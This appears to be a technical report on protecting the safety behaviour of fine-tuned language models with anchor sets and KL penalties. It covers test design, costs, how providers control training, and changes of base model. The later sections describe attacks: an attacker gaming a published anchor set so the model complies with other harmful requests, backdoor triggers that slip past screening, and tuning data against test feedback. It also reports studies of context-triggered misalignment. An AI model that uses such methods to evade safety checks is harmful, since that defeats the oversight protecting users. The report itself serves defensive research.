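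Their results with a KL penalty also bear on the choice of anchors. They added the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning with a weight of 0.1. They list no separate anchors, so they presumably applied it to the training documents. The table shows scores after training on the news stories.

| Model | IFEval, before | IFEval, ordinary | IFEval, with KL | MATH, before | MATH, ordinary | MATH, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
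| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.7 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 49.9 | 24.5 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3 | 68.1 | 64.9 | 20.9 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 72.7 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 37.2 | 23.9 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 75.5 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 70.3 |

The same penalty prevented nearly all forgetting in Qwen2.5-3B but very little in the larger Qwen2.5 model. Llama followed instructions worse with the penalty than without it. Matching on one kind of text did not reliably protect behaviour on another, at least at this penalty weight.

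Padmanabhan and colleagues did find that the abilities a model gained most in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, were the ones that suffered most in later fine-tuning. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between gain and loss was 0.83 to 0.98 on three models and 0.56 on Qwen3-8B. The measure somewhat favours a positive correlation, because an unusually high score for the assistant model inflates both the gain and the loss. The study didn't test refusals, but refusals also come from post-training, so one would expect them to be among the first abilities lost.

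*Conditional misalignment* also offers limited support for using the training data as a warning. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B on deliberately wrong trivia answers from sources that differed in how closely they resembled the model's own output. The less probable the training answers were under the model, the more misaligned it later was under prompts related to the training prompt. A provider can compute this probability before training, so it may give some indication of misalignment under such prompts, even if drift after training is a poor indicator of lost skills.

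Drift on harmful prompts is a more promising measure. *DataShield* scores each harmless training example by how far its answer moves the model's activations in the direction that separates compliance from refusal. It then fine-tunes on either the 1,000 highest-scoring or the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples and computes the KL from the original model at each token of answers to HEx-PHI requests. The high-scoring examples changed the distributions a great deal, mostly in the first few tokens, while the low-scoring ones hardly changed them.

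The harmful-response rates followed the same pattern. When the examples came from Dolly, a set of human-written instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate on HEx-PHI rose from 5.9% to 91.0% with the high-scoring examples and fell to 1.4% with the low-scoring ones. On HarmBench, whose requests played no part in the KL measurement, the rate rose from 3.5% to 86.5% with the high-scoring examples and fell to 0.0% with the low-scoring ones. The group that caused more drift on one set of harmful prompts also caused more harmful responses on another. The comparison uses two extreme groups of training data, so it doesn't show how well the KL would rank models with moderate damage.

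A model can also become more cautious while staying close to the original in KL. The low-scoring models stayed close, yet their harmful-response rate on DirectHarm4, another set of harmful requests, fell from 12.8% to 2.0%. A provider therefore needs a separate check for over-refusal.

### How to test an anchor set

A test of transfer has to leave out something that the anchors cover and then ask the model about it. Four kinds of difference deserve a separate test group:

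| What the anchors leave out | How to build the test group | Baseline needed |
|---|---|---|
| A harm category, such as malware | Remove all requests in that category from the anchors, and repeat for each category | Rates after ordinary fine-tuning |
| A prompt format, such as role-play or a supplied harmful opening | Rewrite held-out requests in the new format | The reference model's rate in that format |
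| A language | Translate held-out requests and have a speaker check them | The reference model's rate in that language |
| The customer's context | Place held-out requests and open-ended questions under the customer's system prompt, template and subject matter | The reference model's answers in the same context |

The baselines matter because a low or high rate can have several causes. If ordinary fine-tuning causes no harm in a category, a low rate there does not show that the anchors helped. If the reference model already complies with many requests in a given language, the rate there may have been high before fine-tuning.

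Experiments on harm categories need results for each category. *Safety at One Shot* trained on one category at a time but reports the rate over all 330 requests. The 16.4% rate that remained after training on the malware example could be spread evenly or concentrated in two or three categories, and the two cases would call for different anchors. With 30 requests per category, zero failures only shows that the rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below about 1% would take 300 requests per category with no failures, or 3,300 across eleven categories.

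Test prompts that share the customer's context are the hardest group to build, because the feature that triggers misalignment may be inconspicuous. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing material for a class. A control model trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions, so the insecure code was the cause. Training on the insecure code left GPT-4o almost unaffected, at 0.3%. A provider can therefore draw its test contexts from the customer's own examples, copying their phrases and subjects as well as their format. Because the effect differs between models, the provider has to repeat the test for each model it fine-tunes.

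A provider that tests only the most extreme data may miss the worst behaviour. On some questions, GPT-4o's misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code in the mixture and then declined. To rule out chance, the researchers trained six models at each of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. The average over all eight questions rose steadily, so it did not show the decline.

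The fine-tuning task used in the test also matters. The Dolly examples that *DataShield* ranked as most damaging were mostly open-ended, such as brainstorming and general questions, and had long answers. Classification and information extraction were the least damaging. Several of the experiments on anchors used SST-2 or AG News, both classification tasks, so their harmless examples were probably among the easier kinds to fine-tune on safely. An anchor set that passes on those tasks should also be tested with training data that has long, open-ended answers.

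Each test group should have a harmless counterpart in the same format and language. For requests about locks, weapons or medicines, the counterpart could ask about lost keys, museum pieces or dosage limits. If the model refused more of these harmless requests after fine-tuning, that would show the anchors had made it more cautious instead of preserving its behaviour.

The provider can also compute the KL from the reference model on the held-out prompts. The KL shows drift before any answer changes, while a harmful-response rate near zero could come from a model that is safe by a wide margin or one that is about to fail. Because an average can hide large changes on a few prompts or tokens, the provider would record the largest KL in each group and compare the first few tokens separately from the rest.

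The provider needs to keep one set of prompts unused until it has fixed the anchors, the penalty weight and the number of training steps. If it tries 20 configurations on the same 300 prompts, and each has a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one shows no failures, assuming the results are independent. Testing the chosen model once on a second set of 300 prompts removes the bias introduced by picking the best result.

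## What must a fine-tuning provider hold, and what does it cost?

Besides its test prompts, a provider needs a way to get the reference model's outputs on the anchors. Depending on where the anchors come from, it may also need prompts, answers, a guard model, or models it has deliberately misaligned.

| Source of anchors | Reference model | Prompts | Safe answers | Access to the customer's data | Guard model | Misaligned models |
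|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's task data | Weights during training | The customer's | None | Yes | Only if the penalty weight varies by example | None |
| Harmful requests | Cached outputs are enough | One to about 100 requests that the model refuses | None for a first-token penalty, otherwise sampled from the reference model | No | To check that the model refuses the anchors | None |
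| Ordinary instructions | Cached outputs or sampled answers | A general instruction set | Sampled from the reference model or taken from the dataset | No | None | Only to select examples by perplexity gap |
| Prompts the model writes | Weights, once, to generate the text | A list of harm topics | The model's own, with unsafe ones revised | No | To find the unsafe answers | None |

Every method trains on the customer's examples, so the fifth column only shows whether the penalty also uses them. Some methods need more than the table lists. To choose its tokens, for example, PACT needs the base model from before safety training, which a provider may not have.

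### Getting the reference from a LoRA adapter

The simplest way to have a reference is to keep a second, frozen copy of the model in memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that takes 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A provider that trains a LoRA adapter doesn't need the copy. A layer with an adapter computes

(W + BA)x

where x is the layer's input, W is the original weight matrix, and A and B are small matrices. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model begins as an exact match for the reference, and leaving out BA recovers the reference at any later point.

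At each step, the provider runs the anchors through the model twice, with the adapter on and with it off, and compares the two outputs. The pass with the adapter off needs no gradient, so the program doesn't have to store its intermediate results. Kaczér and colleagues get their reference outputs this way, without loading a second copy of the model. They ran all their experiments on single GPUs with at most 80 GB of memory, while two copies of their 32-billion-parameter model would have taken 128 GB at 16 bits.

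If the provider trains all the weights, W changes too, so the provider has to keep a frozen copy of it or store the reference outputs before training.

### Storing the reference outputs

If the anchors are fixed, the provider can compute the reference outputs once and cache them. The size of the cache depends on what it stores. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Every row except the first is for 256 prompts with 128-token answers, or 32,768 positions.

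| What the provider stores | Size |
|---|---|
| Hidden states at the last token of eight prompts | 65 KB |
| The sampled answers alone, as token numbers | 131 KB |
| The 20 most likely tokens at each position | 3.9 MB |
| Hidden states at every position | 268 MB |
| Full distributions at every position | 8.4 GB |

The full distributions take 32,768 × 128,256 × 2 bytes. Each top-20 entry takes six bytes, two for the probability and four for the token number. The token number needs more than two bytes because two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens.

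The top-20 list is about 2,000 times smaller than the full distributions, but it leaves out the tokens that matter most on a harmful request. Suppose the 20 tokens hold 99% of the reference model's probability and "Sure" is not among them. Fine-tuning then moves 30% of each token's probability to "Sure". If the provider rescales both models' probabilities to sum to 1 over the 20 tokens, the two lists are identical and the penalty is zero, even though the model now complies about 30% of the time.

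The provider can fix this by adding a 21st entry for the combined probability of all other tokens, which is 0.01 in the reference model and 0.31 in the fine-tuned one. The forward KL over the 21 entries is then 0.32. It still doesn't measure shifts of probability among the other tokens. If "Sure" rose from 0.0001 to 0.009 and the rest of that group fell by the same total amount, the full KL would be about 0.02, but the 21-entry KL would be zero.

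Leaving out the 21st entry without rescaling causes a milder problem. The penalty does react to the move towards "Sure", but its gradient is no longer zero at the start. The penalty pushes the model to put all of its probability on the 20 tokens, which makes it more confident than the reference.

Storing the hidden states at every position avoids these losses. Multiplying a hidden state by the original unembedding matrix recovers the full distribution, apart from rounding errors, and the states take up 31 times less space than the distributions.

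Caching works much less well for the other choices in the penalty. Reverse KL needs the reference probabilities of tokens that a top-20 list drops. When it is computed over whole answers, it also uses fresh samples, so the reference outputs can't be computed in advance. For customer data, the full distributions are usually too large to cache. They would take about 308 GB for 6,000 examples with 200-token answers, so running the model again with the adapter off is more practical.

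### What the penalty adds to a training run

Most of the cost is extra computation during training, which depends on how much anchor text each step processes. Lu and colleagues measured it for hidden-state anchoring, which penalizes changes to the last hidden state of each harmful prompt. Training took 1.07 times as much computation with eight anchors as without the penalty, and 1.18 to 1.39 times as much with sixteen or more. Their algorithm runs the whole anchor set at every step, so computation grows with the size of the set. A provider with hundreds of anchors could draw eight at random for each step and keep the increase near the lower figure.

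Adding eight anchors to the batches of 32 increases the number of sequences by a quarter but the compute by only 7%, probably because the anchors are short questions without answers. Anchors with full answers take more compute. *InstructReplay* mixes anchor and task sequences equally, which should roughly double the training compute if the sequences are about equally long. An adversarial search like the one in *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* takes even more, because every search step needs its own forward and backward pass.

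Kaczér and colleagues call the overhead of a KL penalty on the customer's own examples negligible, but they give no timings. Elsewhere they assume that training on an example takes nine times as much computation as a forward pass, which implies that the penalty's extra forward pass adds about 11% to the computation. The penalty also compares two sets of output probabilities, each of which takes up about 1 GB of memory for 4,096 tokens at 16 bits.

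When a provider matches distributions by mixing sampled answers into the training data, raising the penalty weight λ lengthens the run. If synthetic examples make up a share r of the data, the run takes 1/(1 − r) = 1 + λ times as long as training on the customer's examples alone. The 10% share in GR-SAP would therefore add 11% to the training time. Fang and colleagues avoid the extra time by fixing the total number of examples, so the synthetic examples replace a tenth of the customer's. A run that keeps all the customer's examples would take ten times as long at a λ of 9, the heaviest setting in *Learning to Stay Safe*. With an explicit penalty, λ is only a multiplier in the loss, so raising it adds no computation.

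Selecting ordinary instructions by perplexity gap, the difference in how well aligned and misaligned models predict an answer, is a one-time computation. In an example from Kaczér and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter model, three misaligned models and 10,000 candidate examples, scoring takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for 100 fine-tuning runs on 6,000 examples each.

That estimate leaves out the training of the three misaligned models. At 0.8 GPU-hours per run, they would add 2.4, for a total of 3.1. This would be negligible for a service with 100 customers, but a team that fine-tunes once would use almost four times as much compute on selection as on its own run. Random instructions would suit that team better, since adding 5% of them increases the compute for one run by about 5%.

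### Who controls the loss?

The holdings matter only to someone who can change the training objective or the training data. Three kinds of party differ in this respect.

In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, and the company runs the training and controls the loss. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, a customer specifies a base model, a training file and a method, and has no way to add a term to the loss. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 safety categories, such as self-harm instructions and illicit advice, and blocks deployment if too many examples in one category fail. The guide doesn't mention any safety data that OpenAI adds to the customer's examples, or any penalty for diverging from the base model, though OpenAI could use either without publishing it.

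OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a second option, in which the customer writes a grader that scores the model's answers and OpenAI trains the model to score higher. The grader can reward refusals of harmful requests. But it scores finished answers, so it can't compare the model's token probabilities with the original model's.

OpenAI is closing this service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Since May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job have been unable to start one. On July 2, OpenAI also excluded organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The rest can create jobs until January 6, 2027, and existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

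Microsoft's undated Azure documentation describes an automatic check of training data during import, which fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. Azure then tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Microsoft later announced that it also tests checkpoints, the partly trained models that a customer gets by pausing a job. Current customers can continue to fine-tune two older OpenAI models, gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, through Microsoft, according to a February 26, 2026 announcement (davevoutila, 2026, *Fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini only on Microsoft Foundry*).

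Screening and testing can miss a careful attacker. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning (2025)* points out that the training data may look innocent and the model may behave well until a prompt contains a trigger that only the attacker knows. An anchor penalty acts during training, so it doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, but the evidence that it stops backdoors comes from a few known triggers. Using it by default also has a commercial cost. Kaczér and colleagues warn that a KL penalty might give disappointing results to customers with unusual tasks, as their experiment with swapped arithmetic operators suggests.

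A customer of such a service can still apply a form of distribution matching through the training file, by sending anchor prompts to the base model and adding its answers to the training examples. The answers have to be sampled from the same model that the customer is about to train. OpenAI's guide also suggests building training sets from a larger model's answers, which is a good way to teach a task but doesn't preserve the smaller model's behaviour. A file of harmful requests might fail a screen like Microsoft's, even if every answer is a refusal.

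Thinking Machines' training service, Tinker, lets customers write their own training loop and supply their own loss function. According to Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* page, the function receives the data and the model's log-probabilities and returns a single number to minimize. Using a custom loss requires one additional forward pass, according to the company's *Loss Functions* page.

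Fireworks AI's *custom train step* page describes the same arrangement in more detail. The company's GPUs run the model and return a log-probability for each token. The customer's computer calculates the loss and its gradient with respect to those log-probabilities, and the GPUs finish the backward pass. Fireworks AI also documents a forward-only pass that computes reference log-probabilities without changing the weights.

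One log-probability per token is enough for some penalties but not for others:

| Penalty | Possible with one log-probability per token? |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the reference model's own answers | Yes |
| Qi and colleagues' constrained loss | Yes, with reference values from a forward-only pass before training |
| Forward KL over the whole vocabulary | No, it needs the probabilities of all the other tokens |
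| Hidden-state anchoring | No, it needs the hidden states |

A customer could estimate the forward KL by averaging ln p − ln q over the tokens of answers sampled from the reference model. This average measures drift, but using it as a loss trains the model exactly as the cross-entropy in the first row does.

In this arrangement the customer decides whether to use a penalty, so the penalty protects a careful customer from accidental damage but does nothing against a malicious one. The company still runs the updates on its own machines and could in principle add the gradient of its own penalty. That would interfere with legitimate research on training methods, which is one reason people use these services.

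Someone who fine-tunes open weights has the reference model and can compute any penalty, but can also leave the penalty out. A developer that publishes its weights can recommend an anchor set but can't require anyone to use it.

### Customer data

Customers often fine-tune on data that they wouldn't publish. OpenAI's *model optimization* guide lists training on proprietary or sensitive data among the benefits. Lu and colleagues assume that the provider has no access to the customer's data. Their loss still includes the customer's examples, so in practice this means that the provider doesn't inspect the examples or use them to design the defence.

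Under that reading, anchors from outside the customer's data raise no new confidentiality problem. Neither does a KL penalty on the customer's examples if the provider computes it during the run, because the same machines already process the text. Caching the reference outputs does create a problem, because a list of the 20 most likely tokens at each position can reveal much of the text. The provider has to protect the cache like the original file and delete both at the same time.

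Methods that read the customer's examples need more care. These include a critic that scores each batch for risk, a filter like the one in DualSelect, and a guard model that screens uploads. If the provider runs them on its own machines, the data go no further than in ordinary fine-tuning. If it sends the examples to another company's model for judging, the customer has to agree.

Confidentiality also conflicts with thorough testing, because test prompts set in the customer's context contain the customer's phrases, formats and subjects. A provider can have a program build these prompts inside the customer's storage area, record only the failure rates, and delete the prompts afterwards. But then no one sees which answers failed, and a customer who wants an explanation has to examine the answers itself.

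### Licences for prompts and answers

A provider that uses a public dataset of harmful requests may have to comply with several sets of terms. The dataset's own licence may allow research but not commercial use, so a paid fine-tuning service couldn't use it even though the published experiments did. If a commercial model wrote the answers, they may carry separate conditions, since some companies restrict using their models' output to train other models. The guard model that filters the data also has a licence.

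The choice of anchor method affects which licences and usage rights a provider needs. A hidden-state or first-token penalty uses only prompts, so the licence terms for the answers don't matter. Sampling answers from the reference model also removes the need for outside answers. In generative replay, the model writes the prompts as well, so the provider needs the right to train on the model's output. A company fine-tuning its own model has that right, but it still needs a licence for the guard model.

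A provider can also write its own requests. Lu and colleagues' pool has only 24, so a small team could write and check a comparable set in a day. A large, varied test set would take much longer and is more likely to require outside data.

### Keeping the anchor set private

Lu and colleagues publish their whole pool of 24 anchors and draw eight for each run. They don't test against an attacker who has read the list.

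Such an attacker could put all 24 requests in the training file with refusals as answers and pair other harmful requests with compliant answers. This would teach the model to treat the anchors differently from everything else, so the penalty would stay near zero while the model complied with other harmful requests. Drawing eight of the 24 anchors at random doesn't help, because the attacker's 24 examples, or 2.4% of a 1,000-example file, cover all 735,471 possible draws.

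This attack might fail, since hidden-state anchoring mostly withstood a similar backdoor attack. But keeping the anchors private takes little effort and prevents the easiest version of the attack. A provider could draw the anchors for each run from several thousand unpublished requests. Generative replay makes this easy, since the provider can sample new prompts whenever it needs them.

A customer might still recover the anchors by using GR-SAP's prompting technique on the fine-tuned model to draw out text like its training data. Anchors that include full answers and appear many times in training are the most exposed. Prompt-only anchors are probably harder to recover because the model is never trained to generate them.

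Test prompts need at least as much secrecy. OpenAI's service reports which of the 13 categories a model failed, so that the customer can add training data and try again. This helps honest customers but also lets an attacker adjust the data until the model passes. A provider can reduce this risk by changing the test prompts between attempts and limiting the number of attempts on similar data.

### When the base model changes

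Cached reference outputs are valid only for the exact model that produced them. A new model may have a different vocabulary, hidden states of a different size or a different template for marking the user's turn. Even if these stay the same, retraining changes the hidden states and the probabilities.

OpenAI's schedule gives an idea of how often this happens. It generally announces retirements at least six months ahead for its main models and three months ahead for specialized variants. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 nano, which customers could fine-tune, and its fine-tuned versions on October 23, 2026, about 18 months after the date in the model's name. It suggests GPT-5.4 nano as the new base.

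Recomputing the cache is the cheapest part of a change. By Kaczér and colleagues' estimate for scoring examples, one pass over 256 prompts with answers would take about 16 seconds on one GPU. The rest takes longer:

- The provider samples new answers from the new model, because the old ones are no longer on-policy.
- It checks again that the new model refuses the harmful anchors.
- It tunes λ again, since the size of a hidden-state penalty depends on the size of the hidden states.
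- It trains new misaligned models if it selects instructions by perplexity gap.

A provider can check for a stale cache at the first training step, when the penalty for departing from the model's original outputs should be zero, apart from rounding. A clearly positive value means the cache came from another model, used another template or was computed at a different numerical precision.

When a customer fine-tunes a model for a second time, the provider must choose which model to use as the reference. OpenAI's service, for example, lets a customer start a job from a model it has already fine-tuned. If the provider uses that model as the new reference, small changes can add up. If each round keeps the KL divergence from the previous model at 0.02 on an anchor prompt, the probability of compliance on that prompt can change by up to 10 percentage points per round, and by up to 30 over three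 rounds.

Keeping the original safety-trained model as the reference prevents this and lets the provider reuse its cached outputs on harmful anchors in every round. A provider using LoRA has to keep the first adapter separate from the base weights, because after a merge, switching off the second adapter gives the previous round's model instead of the original. On the customer's own data, the original reference would pull the model away from what it learned in the first round, so the previous round's model may be a better reference there.
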